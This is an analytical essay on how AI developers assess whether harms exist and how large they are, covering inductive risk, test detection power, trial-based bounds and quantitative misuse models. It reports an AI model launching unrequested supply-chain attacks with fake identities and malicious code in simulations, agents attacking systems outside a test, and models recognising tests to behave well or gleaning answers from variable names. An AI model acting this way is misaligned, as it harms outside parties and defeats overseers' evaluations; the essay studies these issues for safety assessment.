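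The committee wanted a "clear conceptual distinction" between assessment and management but advised against moving assessment to a separate organisation. It had compared several agencies and found that no structure was clearly better than the others. Assessors and managers need to talk to each other, and an outside body would be slower to produce what the agencies needed. The committee also thought the main problem was a shortage of data, which reorganising wouldn't fix.

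In 2009 the National Academies kept the distinction but changed the order of work. EPA assessments had become very slow. The one for trichloroethylene, a chemical linked to cancer, had been under way since the 1980s. The committee wanted officials to list the possible actions first, and then to assess risks in enough detail to choose between them. This fits case A, where learning whether the harm exists is worth 9.88 only because the safeguard costs much less than the loss. If the only safeguard cost 2,000, the developer wouldn't install it even if it knew the harm was real, so the test would be worth nothing for that decision. The questions are therefore distinct, but someone needs a rough idea of the safeguard's cost before deciding how hard to investigate whether the harm exists.

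The same committee found that assessors often left out chemicals that nobody had studied enough. Because the final estimate didn't describe those risks, they carried "no weight in decision-making". This was a particularly bad way of mixing up the questions, since it treated not knowing whether a harm exists as zero harm. A single total can hide that kind of mistake, which is easier to spot in a list of what the assessors have and haven't settled.

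British regulators have sometimes divided the work between institutions. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) explains that the regulator judged what safeguards nuclear power stations should have and left Parliament to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the remaining risks. Frontier AI companies mostly do both jobs themselves, as OpenAI did with Astra, although an attack would also harm people who have no say in whether to accept the remaining risk.

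### Rudner's case against clean separation

All of these arrangements assume that people can establish whether a harm exists before anyone considers costs. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that they can't. His argument, now known as the argument from inductive risk, starts from the premise that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. No evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical judgement.

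Rudner pointed out that we would demand much stronger evidence before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Statisticians also choose how much evidence to require when they pick a significance level. A scientist who uses the common 5% level is willing to find an effect one time in twenty when none exists. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

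In case A, if "the harm exists" means "the harm is likely enough for us to act on", the developer should say the harm exists once its probability passes 1.2%. If the possible loss were 20 instead of 1,000, the developer should wait until the probability reached 60%. Under this definition, the standard of proof for existence depends on the size of the harm and the cost of the safeguard. If a developer refuses to call the pathway real until it is 95% sure, and that finding decides whether it installs the safeguard, it is acting as if the loss were under 13, even if it considers that standard neutral and scientific.

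The capability thresholds in frontier safety frameworks are open to the same criticism. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology without being certain that it met the threshold, because it thought missing a danger would be worse than raising a false alarm. That may well have been the right decision, but it wasn't a purely factual finding.

### Jeffrey's reply and later answers

Jeffrey agreed that anyone who declares a hypothesis true enough to act on is making a value judgement. He concluded that scientists should report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses, and leave the decisions to the people who have to act.

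His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. The evidence that it doesn't could be good enough for a vet inoculating a pet monkey but not for a doctor inoculating a child. A scientist who only accepts or rejects the batch will serve one of them badly. If the scientist instead reports the probability that it contains live virus, each can decide according to what is at stake.

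An AI developer is in much the same position, since one finding about a model affects many decisions. Suppose new evidence in case A raised the chance that the harm is real to 5%, for an expected loss of 50. A filter that costs 12 would be worth installing, but cancelling the model at a cost of 200 would not. The 5% estimate would be a good guide to both choices, whereas simply assuming that the harm does or does not exist would not.

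Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, and that accepting this hypothesis also requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. He counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view. He also acknowledged that his view needed a satisfactory theory of probability and looked nothing like ordinary science, in which textbooks print Maxwell's equations without a degree of confidence beside them.

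Rudner's reply seems weaker than his original argument, because a small error in a probability usually does less damage than a wrong yes or no. But it has some merit near a break-even point. In case A, a report of 1.5% leads to a safeguard and a report of 1% does not. Someone has to decide how much work to put into telling those two figures apart, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be.

Philosophers still disagree about who was right. In 1982, Audi called Rudner's argument perhaps the most plausible of its kind so far, and Dressel notes that many specialists now reject the idea of value-free science, either as impossible or as a poor ideal. Isaac Levi objected that Rudner had conflated deciding what to believe with deciding what to do, and that only the second requires value judgements. Henschen, in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* (2021), argues that two of Rudner's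 best-known defenders, Heather Douglas and Torsten Wilholt, have failed to refute either Levi or Jeffrey.

Levi's distinction helps a developer, which can believe that a harm is probably not real and still act as though it were. It helps less when the developer has to tell others what it believes. *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* concedes that critics were right to fault Rudner's original argument, but rebuilds it for scientists who advise policymakers. The new version concerns the form in which advisers have to report their results, and the difference between private and public decisions. Form might matter for AI companies' ratings, for example. Anthropic rates some risks as "very low" or "low", so an assessor whose estimate lies near the boundary has to choose one. The choice could leave people exposed if the assessor rounds down, or lead to unnecessary restrictions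 if they round up.

Jeffrey's advice removes most of the value judgement from a finding about whether a harm exists, but some remains because assessors still choose which tests to run, how to extrapolate from the results and where to round. The National Research Council found the same in chemical risk assessment, where assessors must choose a mathematical model to predict the effects of low doses from those of high ones. It asked agencies to write down the basis for each such choice.

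A developer could do the same in case A. It could report a 1% chance that the pathway is real, give the range its experts would defend, and state separately that it installs the safeguard when that chance is above 1.2%, because the safeguard costs 12 and the possible loss is 1,000. A virologist could then dispute the 1%, and a customer or a regulator could dispute the 12. Rudner similarly thought scientists would be more objective if they were precise about the value judgements they would be making anyway.

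## When it is unknown whether a harm exists

Before a developer can assign a 1% probability to a harm pathway, someone has to think of the pathway and someone has to test the model for it. Thinking of pathways adds to the list of possible harms, while testing raises or lowers the probability of a harm already on the list. Companies' published policies cover testing in far more detail than the search for new pathways.

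### Finding pathways nobody has listed

Threat modelling usually starts with a disaster and works backwards. Meta's framework, for example, starts from outcomes such as a fully automated break-in at a well-protected company, then sets out the events that could lead to them and the abilities a model would need. But people can only work backwards from disasters they have imagined. Open-ended red-teaming relies less on foresight, because testers try to get a model to do harm without a checklist of what to look for, and so does incident review, because it starts from something that has already gone wrong.

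In the summer of 2026, developers probably learned more from incidents than from either of the other methods. OpenAI learned from the break-in at Hugging Face that its agents might attack systems outside a test without anyone asking them to. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) cites four published reports of such incidents, including one about a Meta model. The institute now looks for the same behaviour in new models, so outsiders are testing for a pathway that few people had previously listed.

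Incident reviews can also uncover pathways to harm that run through a company's own safeguards. Anthropic found that a setting meant for internal use had switched off the classifier that stops its models from giving out dangerous biological information. The classifier was off for about 50,000 outside contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, over roughly 133 million exchanges (吕, 2026, *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). The setting also switched off logging, so Anthropic's normal monitoring missed the gap. The company later found no evidence of misuse, but the missing logs presumably made misuse harder to find.

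Companies commit to very little of this searching in their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies with published frameworks on 65 criteria, including whether the company commits to a process for identifying new kinds of risk. All twelve scored between 0 and 10% on that criterion. A framework scores 0% if it doesn't mention the subject and 10% if it barely acknowledges it. Amazon and G42 suggest that red-teaming may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks", but none of the twelve sets out to discover harms outside its existing categories. No company scored above 10% for feeding its red-teamers' findings back into its risk models, either.

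The companies scored somewhat better on identifying risks in general, which includes sorting known risks and modelling how they could unfold. Their scores ranged from 7% to 32%, with a median of 16%.

Stelling and colleagues graded what companies promise in their frameworks, and companies may do better in practice. For instance, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but a practice earns credit only if it appears in the framework. They also judged Anthropic on version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced. OpenAI learned from the Hugging Face break-in without having promised to look for new kinds of harm. But no company has committed to such a search, so outsiders can't count on one.

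Companies can also leave a harm off the list because they know too little about it. Cohere excludes radiological and nuclear risks, and risks from models that act or copy themselves autonomously, because it considers research into their likelihood immature. OpenAI and Meta include a risk only if it is plausible and measurable, among other requirements. These rules keep the list manageable, but they can exclude a harm because it is unknown, much as EPA assessors left out chemicals that nobody had studied.

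### How much a clean test proves

Once a pathway is on the list, the developer can test for it. Finding nothing is evidence that the pathway is absent only if the test would probably have detected a real one. The probability that a test detects a real pathway is called its detection power.

Imagine 1,000 models, 100 of which have a dangerous ability, and a test that never raises a false alarm. If the test catches the ability 80% of the time, it flags 80 of the dangerous models and misses 20. All 900 harmless models pass too, so 20 of the 920 models that pass are dangerous, or 2.2%. If the test catches the ability only 30% of the time, 70 of the 970 models that pass are dangerous, or 7.2%. The first test cuts the original 10% by more than three-quarters, and the second barely changes it. In general,

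probability after a clean result = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

where p is the probability before the test and d is the detection power.

Even a good test may not change a decision. In case A, the developer broke even at a 1.2% probability that the model has the ability. If the probability starts at 10%, a clean result from the 80% test lowers it to 2.2%, so the developer should install the safeguard with or without the test. For a clean result to justify leaving the safeguard out, the test would have to catch the ability about 89% of the time.

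False alarms matter mainly when the test finds something, and have little effect on the probability of harm after a clean result. If the 80% test wrongly flagged 5% of harmless models, that probability would be 2.3% instead of 2.2%.

A developer that has only weak tests for an ability can run several of them. If five tests each catch the ability 30% of the time, and they miss it for unrelated reasons, together they will catch it 83% of the time. If they all miss it for the same reason, such as nobody giving the model the right tools, running all five is little better than running one.

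### Many trials without a failure

Some harms depend on how often a model does something, such as exceeding its instructions. A developer testing for such a harm may run many trials and see no failures. If the model fails in a fraction f of trials, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for f gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials with no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, and after 3,000, that it is below 0.1%.

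These bounds are not very reassuring for a widely used model. OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. Astra showed some serious misbehaviour, with about half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if it had shown none, the bound would have been about one failure in 18,000 tasks. A model that carried out a million tasks a day could fail about 55 times a day and still be within that bound.

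The bound also depends on several assumptions:

- The trials are independent. Three hundred rewordings of one request may tell the developer little more than a single trial.
- They resemble the conditions in which people will use the model.
- Whoever or whatever grades the trials notices every failure.
- The model and its behaviour stay the same afterwards.
- The developer didn't train the model on the same scenarios until the failures stopped. If it did, the clean run mostly confirms that the training worked on those scenarios.

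Astra's results show how much the second assumption matters. It never attacked the surrounding systems in the tests that OpenAI modelled on the Hugging Face break-in. On 28 September, almost four weeks after Astra's release, AISI published results from a similar test. The institute asked Astra to complete a hacking evaluation in a world simulated by another AI system, and watched whether it attacked anything outside the task. Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, which target software that other people's systems rely on, in 29.2% of the simulations (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). It created fake identities and slipped malicious code into simulated open-source projects. It made unrequested attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, which had looked far worse in OpenAI's tests.

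Luck can't plausibly explain the difference. At a true rate of 29.2%, ten trials would all be clean only about 3% of the time, and OpenAI presumably ran many more. Safeguards can't explain it either, because both organisations tested Astra without its protections against hacking. The most likely explanation is that Astra behaves differently in the two kinds of scenario. If so, a bound from OpenAI's trials applies only to scenarios like OpenAI's. The 29.2% is limited in the same way, so it isn't an estimate of how often Astra would attack real systems.

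### What weakens a test

Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best, and poor elicitation lowers detection power. Astra needed 29 hours for its first break-out from a browser, so a test that stopped after a day would have found no break-outs. OpenAI had also given it web access and up to 64 helper agents. For some biology tests, the company uses a "helpful-only" version of the model, which it trains not to refuse, because a refusal and a lack of ability can produce the same score.

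Testers can partly make up for weak elicitation by setting a task easier than the one they are worried about. In one of OpenAI's new biology tests, the model sees laboratory measurements for about half of a set of variants of a human protein and has to predict the rest. OpenAI considers this easier than the open-ended design work behind its Critical threshold for biology, so a model that does badly on the test probably can't do that work. Astra scored 0.40 against a provisional threshold of 0.60, and it also fell short on three other tests of Critical ability. These results are decent evidence that Astra lacks that ability, but they would be stronger if the thresholds were less provisional. OpenAI finds the thresholds difficult to set and based most of them on its own discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts.

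Models may also recognise a test. Suppose a dangerous model recognises the 80% test half the time and then behaves well. The detection power falls to 40%, and a clean result lowers the probability that the model is dangerous only from 10% to 6.3%. More tests of the same kind may not help, because a model that recognises one will probably recognise the others. Testers sometimes leave clues by accident. OpenAI retired one biology test partly because unfinished versions of its models had worked out the number of correct answers from the name of a variable.

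Nobody knows how often models recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic's August risk report lists among its limitations the possibility that this happens more often than the company believes. The limitation bears mainly on the company's argument about undetected misalignment, because a model that misbehaves when nobody is watching has good reason to behave well on a test of conduct. Recognising a test of ability gives a model no reason to do badly on it unless the model has something to hide.

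Another problem is saturation, when models already score close to the maximum on a test. Developers often argue that a model can't do something dangerous because it fails at something easier. Once the model succeeds at the easier task, that argument no longer works, but the success doesn't prove that the model can do the dangerous thing. The developer then has no evidence either way until it finds a harder test. OpenAI retired two hacking tests for this reason and had others ready to replace them. Anthropic had more trouble with its tests of AI research.

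### Anthropic's lower confidence about automated research

The fear is that models will speed up AI research so much that people can't keep the resulting systems safe. Anthropic uses an early-warning threshold of "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates", as quoted by SiliconANGLE. A test score can't directly show whether a company has reached it.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers, and that the risk was therefore very low. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were already saturated, and the company relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR noted that one respondent never directly answered whether the model was less likely than not to become a drop-in replacement for a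 junior researcher within three months.

On 14 August, Anthropic again concluded that it had not reached the threshold, but said it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that Anthropic was less confident because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

Anthropic did have one test on which models were still well below the maximum score. CoBench contains 449 problems from the company's real research and engineering work. An unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thought that a model able to replace its technical staff would score at least 85%, according to 吕. This is reasonable evidence that Model 2 couldn't replace the staff, but weaker evidence about the threshold, because a company might double its pace while still needing all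 of its people. The scores were also hard to interpret, since Mythos 5 scored lower than the earlier Mythos Preview.

METR then spent months examining the question with access to Anthropic's private data, and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, which neither establishes nor rules out a doubling.

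Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

That same week, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already met it. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold also requires the speed-up to plausibly come from AI doing the research instead of from more computing power.

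Anthropic's August judgement may have been correct. But the company's best tests were saturated, so little of its evidence would have looked different if the judgement had been wrong. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure, so this problem may get worse.

### "Ruled out", "found" and "cannot rule out"

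A developer should say "we ruled it out" only if it ran tests that would probably have found the pathway, the tests found nothing, and the remaining probability, though not zero, is too low to affect its decisions.

A developer needs less testing to say "we found it", because one sound demonstration is enough, however many other attempts failed. But the developer should be clear about what it found. When Astra broke into a browser in a laboratory, OpenAI learned that one step on a pathway to harm was possible. An attacker would still have to get past the safeguards and use the model against somebody.

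A developer might say "we cannot rule it out" in at least two situations that call for different responses. Its tests may have found worrying signs that fall short of proof, which should raise its estimate of how likely the harm is to exist. Or the tests may have been too weak to show anything, which should leave the estimate about where it was. A developer that uses the phrase should explain which it means.

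Anthropic used this middle category in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of security measures and protections against misuse. It took this precaution because it could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model could do so.

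### Astra, from 7 August to 1 September

OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, and announced this the next day. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused work that did not meet its new security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and tests. It also told the US government that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

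Part of the slowdown came from the Hugging Face break-in, a harm OpenAI had found, rather than from doubt about Astra. After the two-week pause that followed the break-in, OpenAI held back some larger training runs for longer. It restarted the biggest of these on 28 August, four days before announcing that Astra was Critical. OpenAI had made the restart depend on new security measures, which were in place by then, and not on a reassuring answer about Astra's abilities.

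By the 1 September announcement, OpenAI had better evidence that Astra's high scores came from real skill. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was weak evidence because it might have come from memory, and its success on the 20 newer flaws was much stronger evidence. In another internal test, where almost all of the flaws were still unknown to the public, Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on one.

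The definition of Critical also requires a model to work without human help. In the long laboratory tests, OpenAI's experts could supervise Astra for safety and check its results, but were not allowed to give it ideas or steer its research. This ruled out another benign explanation, that skilled people had done the hard part.

Irregular's results were evidence against applying the Critical label. Neither Astra nor its predecessor solved any of the outside laboratory's seven hardest challenges. OpenAI had already watched Astra break into a well-protected system, so these failures didn't change the conclusion that it could. They did matter for the label, because one or two successes may not meet its definition, and OpenAI had to use judgement to decide whether it applied.

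Later evidence supports that judgement. On 1 December, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described a simulated company network that the institute built with a reviewed security design and no deliberate way in. With their safeguards off, both models solved the exercise, which was the institute's hardest of this kind so far.

### If a developer can rule out almost nothing

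A developer can rule out almost nothing, so it might seem unreasonable to act on "cannot rule out". A clean test lowers the probability of a harm but not to zero. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is also above zero. Taken literally, a rule requiring precautions whenever a developer can't exclude a harm would apply to every model, including ones that everyone considers harmless.

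OpenAI clearly didn't take the phrase literally, because it was willing to place GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical until Astra's results changed its mind. The phrase makes sense if it means the probability is above the level at which the developer would act, which was 1.2% in case A. OpenAI gave no such level in its August statement, so outsiders could not tell how much doubt would lead it to stop work.

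Acting on doubt is also easier to defend when the precaution is temporary and better evidence is expected. OpenAI paused some work for a few weeks and used the time to run slower, more informative tests. If the tests had shown that Astra was well below the threshold, the company would have lost little more than those weeks. The safeguards it kept after release also placed some burden on legitimate users, so the firmer finding was more important for justifying them than for justifying the pause.

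The objection is stronger when the doubt comes from weak tests, because waiting won't remove that doubt. Anthropic could not have settled its question about automated research by pausing for a month and rerunning the same saturated tests. It reported its lower confidence a week after OpenAI's announcement about Astra and, according to Axios, did not slow its development broadly. METR's review gives some support to that choice. METR found other reasons to think a catastrophe was unlikely, even though Anthropic may have been unable to rule out that it had crossed an early-warning threshold.

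Anthropic has also argued, in the February 2026 version of its policy, that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections. This argument is about the benefits and drawbacks of a pause. It would apply equally if Anthropic had found the harm, so it isn't a reason to think that the harm doesn't exist.

Incentives seem to me the best reason for acting on "cannot rule out" anyway.

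A rule that requires burdensome precautions while a harm is in doubt gives a developer a reason to build more sensitive tests, since only those can rule the harm out and end the precautions. Without such a rule, the developer does better with insensitive tests that never find anything. But this incentive works only for harms that are already on the list. A developer never has to rule out a harm that nobody has named, so the rule gives it no reason to search for new ones and may even discourage it from searching.

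## When the size of a harm is unknown

No laboratory test can directly measure how much damage attackers would do with a model like Astra, so analysts estimate the factors that determine the damage and multiply them together.

### A simple risk model

For one type of attack, the loss that a model adds in a year is

added loss = number of actors × attempts by each × (success rate with the model − success rate without it) × damage per success

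Suppose 200 criminal groups each attack 10 companies a year, and each successful attack does $1 million of damage. If the model raises their success rate from 2% to 3%, 20 more of their 2,000 attacks succeed each year, adding $20 million in damage.

An analyst would rarely know any of these inputs exactly. The table gives an invented 90% range for each and shows how much the answer changes when only that input varies.

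| Input | Low | Central | High | Added loss, changing only this input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 200 | 400 | $10 million to $40 million |
| Attempts by each | 5 | 10 | 20 | $10 million to $40 million |
| Gain in success rate | 0.2 points | 1 point | 5 points | $4 million to $100 million |
| Damage per success | $0.5 million | $1 million | $2 million | $10 million to $40 million |

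Multiplying all the low values gives $0.5 million and multiplying all the high ones gives $800 million, but the analyst is unlikely to be wrong in the same direction on all four inputs. The usual solution is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each input from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. If the inputs vary independently and follow lognormal distributions (a common choice when an estimate might be off by some multiple), 90% of the results fall between about $3 million and $150 million.

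Most of that spread comes from uncertainty about the gain in success rate. If the analyst learned that the gain was exactly one point, the range would narrow to between $6 million and $66 million. Learning the exact number of criminal groups would barely help, because the range would still be $3 million to $132 million. A developer with money for one study should therefore measure how much the model helps attackers.

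The average of the simulated results is about $42 million, twice the central estimate, because unusually high results raise the average more than unusually low ones reduce it. The average is the right figure for a developer that goes by expected cost. If that developer used the central estimate instead, it would reject a $30 million safeguard that would prevent the whole loss, even though the safeguard costs less than the average loss.

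The formula assumes that the model changes only the success rate. The model might also attract new criminals, let each group attack more often, or help them hit richer targets. In that case, the analyst has to subtract the total loss without the model from the total loss with it.

### Marginal and absolute risk

The absolute risk is the total loss with the model available, $60 million in this example. The marginal risk is the difference between that loss and the loss in some baseline. If the baseline is a world without the model or anything like it, the marginal risk is $20 million.

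Marginal risk can depend heavily on the choice of baseline. If rival models already let criminals succeed 2.9% of the time, the new model adds only $2 million. If ten developers release models one after another, each raising the success rate by 0.1 percentage points, each can truthfully report a marginal risk of $2 million while the absolute risk climbs from $40 million to $60 million. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this "boiling frog" problem and note that developers use different baselines.

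For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares a model's help with a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release can't shrink the measured difference. Marginal risk is still the relevant figure for some decisions. For example, withholding a model that would add $2 million of harm prevents at most $2 million of harm, whatever the total. Anthropic's August risk report covers both marginal and total risk, which Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026).

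The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) shows how hard even a narrow comparison can be. The developer gave novices five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, using either its own model, Beam, or Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. An expert graded the plans. Because the sample was small and included a significant outlier, the developer said it could conclude only that neither model gave novices material help. That is a surprisingly strong conclusion for a small sample. It might be justified if all the plans were poor, but comparing two models doesn't show how much either one adds to what novices could do without AI.

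### What recent models of misuse found

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They broke each attack into steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it, and multiplied the probabilities of completing them. They first estimated the annual loss without AI, then asked how each input would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks.

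Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one scenario, ransomware against a small company. Each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They discussed their answers and then estimated again. This took so much expert time that the researchers used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts for the other scenarios.

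The estimates implied that the best AI of autumn 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. But in the scenario both groups assessed, the human experts' estimate of the increase was in places more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The two groups mostly agreed about probabilities but disagreed about quantities, such as the number of attackers, where the simulated experts' figures were up to 70% lower. The human experts also disagreed with one another most about quantities.

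Murray and colleagues found that all four main inputs contributed similarly to the uncertainty, so no single study would narrow the range much. They advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now. They published the numbers partly so that other experts could find the estimates they disagree with, which is hard to do with a purely verbal assessment.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) presents a newer model with a much larger headline figure. It estimates that unrestricted public access to an AI system as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in cyber harm. Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts.

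The estimate starts from about $500 billion a year in global cybercrime (90% range: $100 billion to $1 trillion). The added harm scales with that figure, so that range alone would put it anywhere from about $14 billion to $136 billion. Most of the other inputs are the researchers' own judgements, and they did not run a simulation to combine the uncertainties. They also left out any help AI gives defenders. About 73% of the harm comes from common attacks such as phishing, where they think defensive AI is most mature. Even if defensive AI offset all of that harm, $18.25 billion would remain.

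Anterola and colleagues make only one strong claim, that public access would add more than $1 billion a year. The claim seems reasonable on their assumptions, because it holds across the whole range for cybercrime. When they applied the same approach to biological weapons, they found too little evidence to justify a number.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, did attempt one, for epidemics that individuals or very small groups start deliberately. The model has six inputs:

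- how many people have various levels of scientific training
- what share of them could make a virus
- what share would be caught or stopped
- what share would try in a given year
- how likely an attack is to become an epidemic
- how many people would then die

The values came from past attacks, comparable events, interviews and forecasting surveys. Without AI help, Righetti estimated a 0.15% chance of such an epidemic each year and 2,000 expected deaths, with a 90% range of 146 to 35,000. Righetti then imagined AI that enabled another 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus and helped people write satisfactory attack plans. Without further safeguards, the annual chance rose to about 1% and expected deaths to 14,000, with a range of 1,200 to 305,000. Six experts and five accomplished forecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimate rose from 2,000 deaths to 8,000.

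Each of Righetti's ranges spans a factor of about 250. The sevenfold increase is probably more reliable than either total, because both totals use the same assumptions about how deadly an epidemic would be and how likely one is to take hold. The 2,000 is the median of the simulated results, and a rough lognormal fit to the range puts the mean about four times higher.

According to Righetti, the largest uncertainties were how many trained biologists would want to attempt an attack and how deadly the worst epidemics would be. Better tests of AI models would reveal little about either.

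One of the inputs, how much AI helps novices with laboratory work, is easier to study. In 2025 the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 5.2% of those with AI models completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group to complete them.

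Those percentages represent roughly four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the true effect of AI could plausibly have been between about nine percentage points worse and six points better. The trial is therefore decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not produce a gain of ten points on these tasks, but much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, though on computer-based tasks rather than laboratory work.

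The trial only modestly lowered forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, from 0.3% to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which AI made novices five times as successful, the median estimate roughly doubled. This response is sensible because someone who can make a virus must still want to release it, avoid being stopped and choose one that spreads.

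Real misuse could eventually provide better evidence. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) examines cases of misuse to estimate how much more harm attackers did with AI than they would have done without it. But a company can study only the attackers it catches, and nobody can observe what they would have done without the model.

### Cut-offs, indicators and labels

Since the ranges are so wide, developers mostly describe size in other ways. One is a severity cut-off, such as OpenAI's cut-off of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A cut-off leaves out probability, and it can miss harm that builds up from small incidents. In the invented example, no attack does more than a few million dollars of damage, so the total could pass $1 billion without any incident reaching the cut-off.

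Cut-offs can differ even within a company. The $1 billion figure is from OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, while Righetti cites $100 billion as the level of "severe harm" in the company's Preparedness Framework. An attack that did $10 billion of damage would be severe under the first policy but not the second.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, separates outcome thresholds, which describe a harm, from risk thresholds, which also take its likelihood into account. "An incident with more than 50 deaths" is an outcome threshold. "Less than a one in 10,000 chance per year of such an incident" is a risk threshold. To use a risk threshold, a developer needs to estimate the probability of the harm. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, as quoted by Anterola and colleagues, refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm includes probability, but without a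 figure outsiders can't tell how much expected harm is too much.

Another approach pairs a risk indicator with a control indicator. A risk indicator, such as how often a model completes a simulated attack, is a proxy for danger. A control indicator, such as how often jailbreaks succeed, measures how well safeguards work. The developer commits in advance to a level of protection for each level of danger.

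Anterola and colleagues, for example, propose stronger safeguards once a model can complete the 32-step network attack at all. Their harm estimate implies that keeping the added harm below $1 billion a year would then require cutting attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them. Auditors could check both conditions more easily than an estimate of harm. But the 1.5% comes from the same uncertain estimate, and a developer could still meet it if the number of attackers doubled.

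Labels such as "very low" and "low" lose the most information. Readers can't multiply a label or compare it with the cost of a safeguard, and two people may use the same label to mean different things. Labels are also hard to prove wrong. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February rating of "very low" for automated research. A reader who agrees with METR still can't tell whether the right label was "low" or something higher.

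Developers could at least use several labels instead of one. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) separately rates how likely AI is to increase the number of attempts, their success rate and their severity, and adds a confidence rating. For AI-enabled coordination, it rates each increase a "realistic possibility", with low confidence. These ratings are still vague, but a reader can see which estimates to question.

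### A safeguard that wasn't running

The expected loss remaining after a safeguard is S × (1 − r), where S is the expected loss without it and r is the share it prevents. So both the estimate and the label depend on whether the safeguard works as the developer believes.

For eleven months, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were off for contractors who gave feedback on its models. The company's February 2026 risk report came out during that time and rated the risk from these weapons "very low". In August, Anthropic wrote that the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic now says the risk in February was "low".

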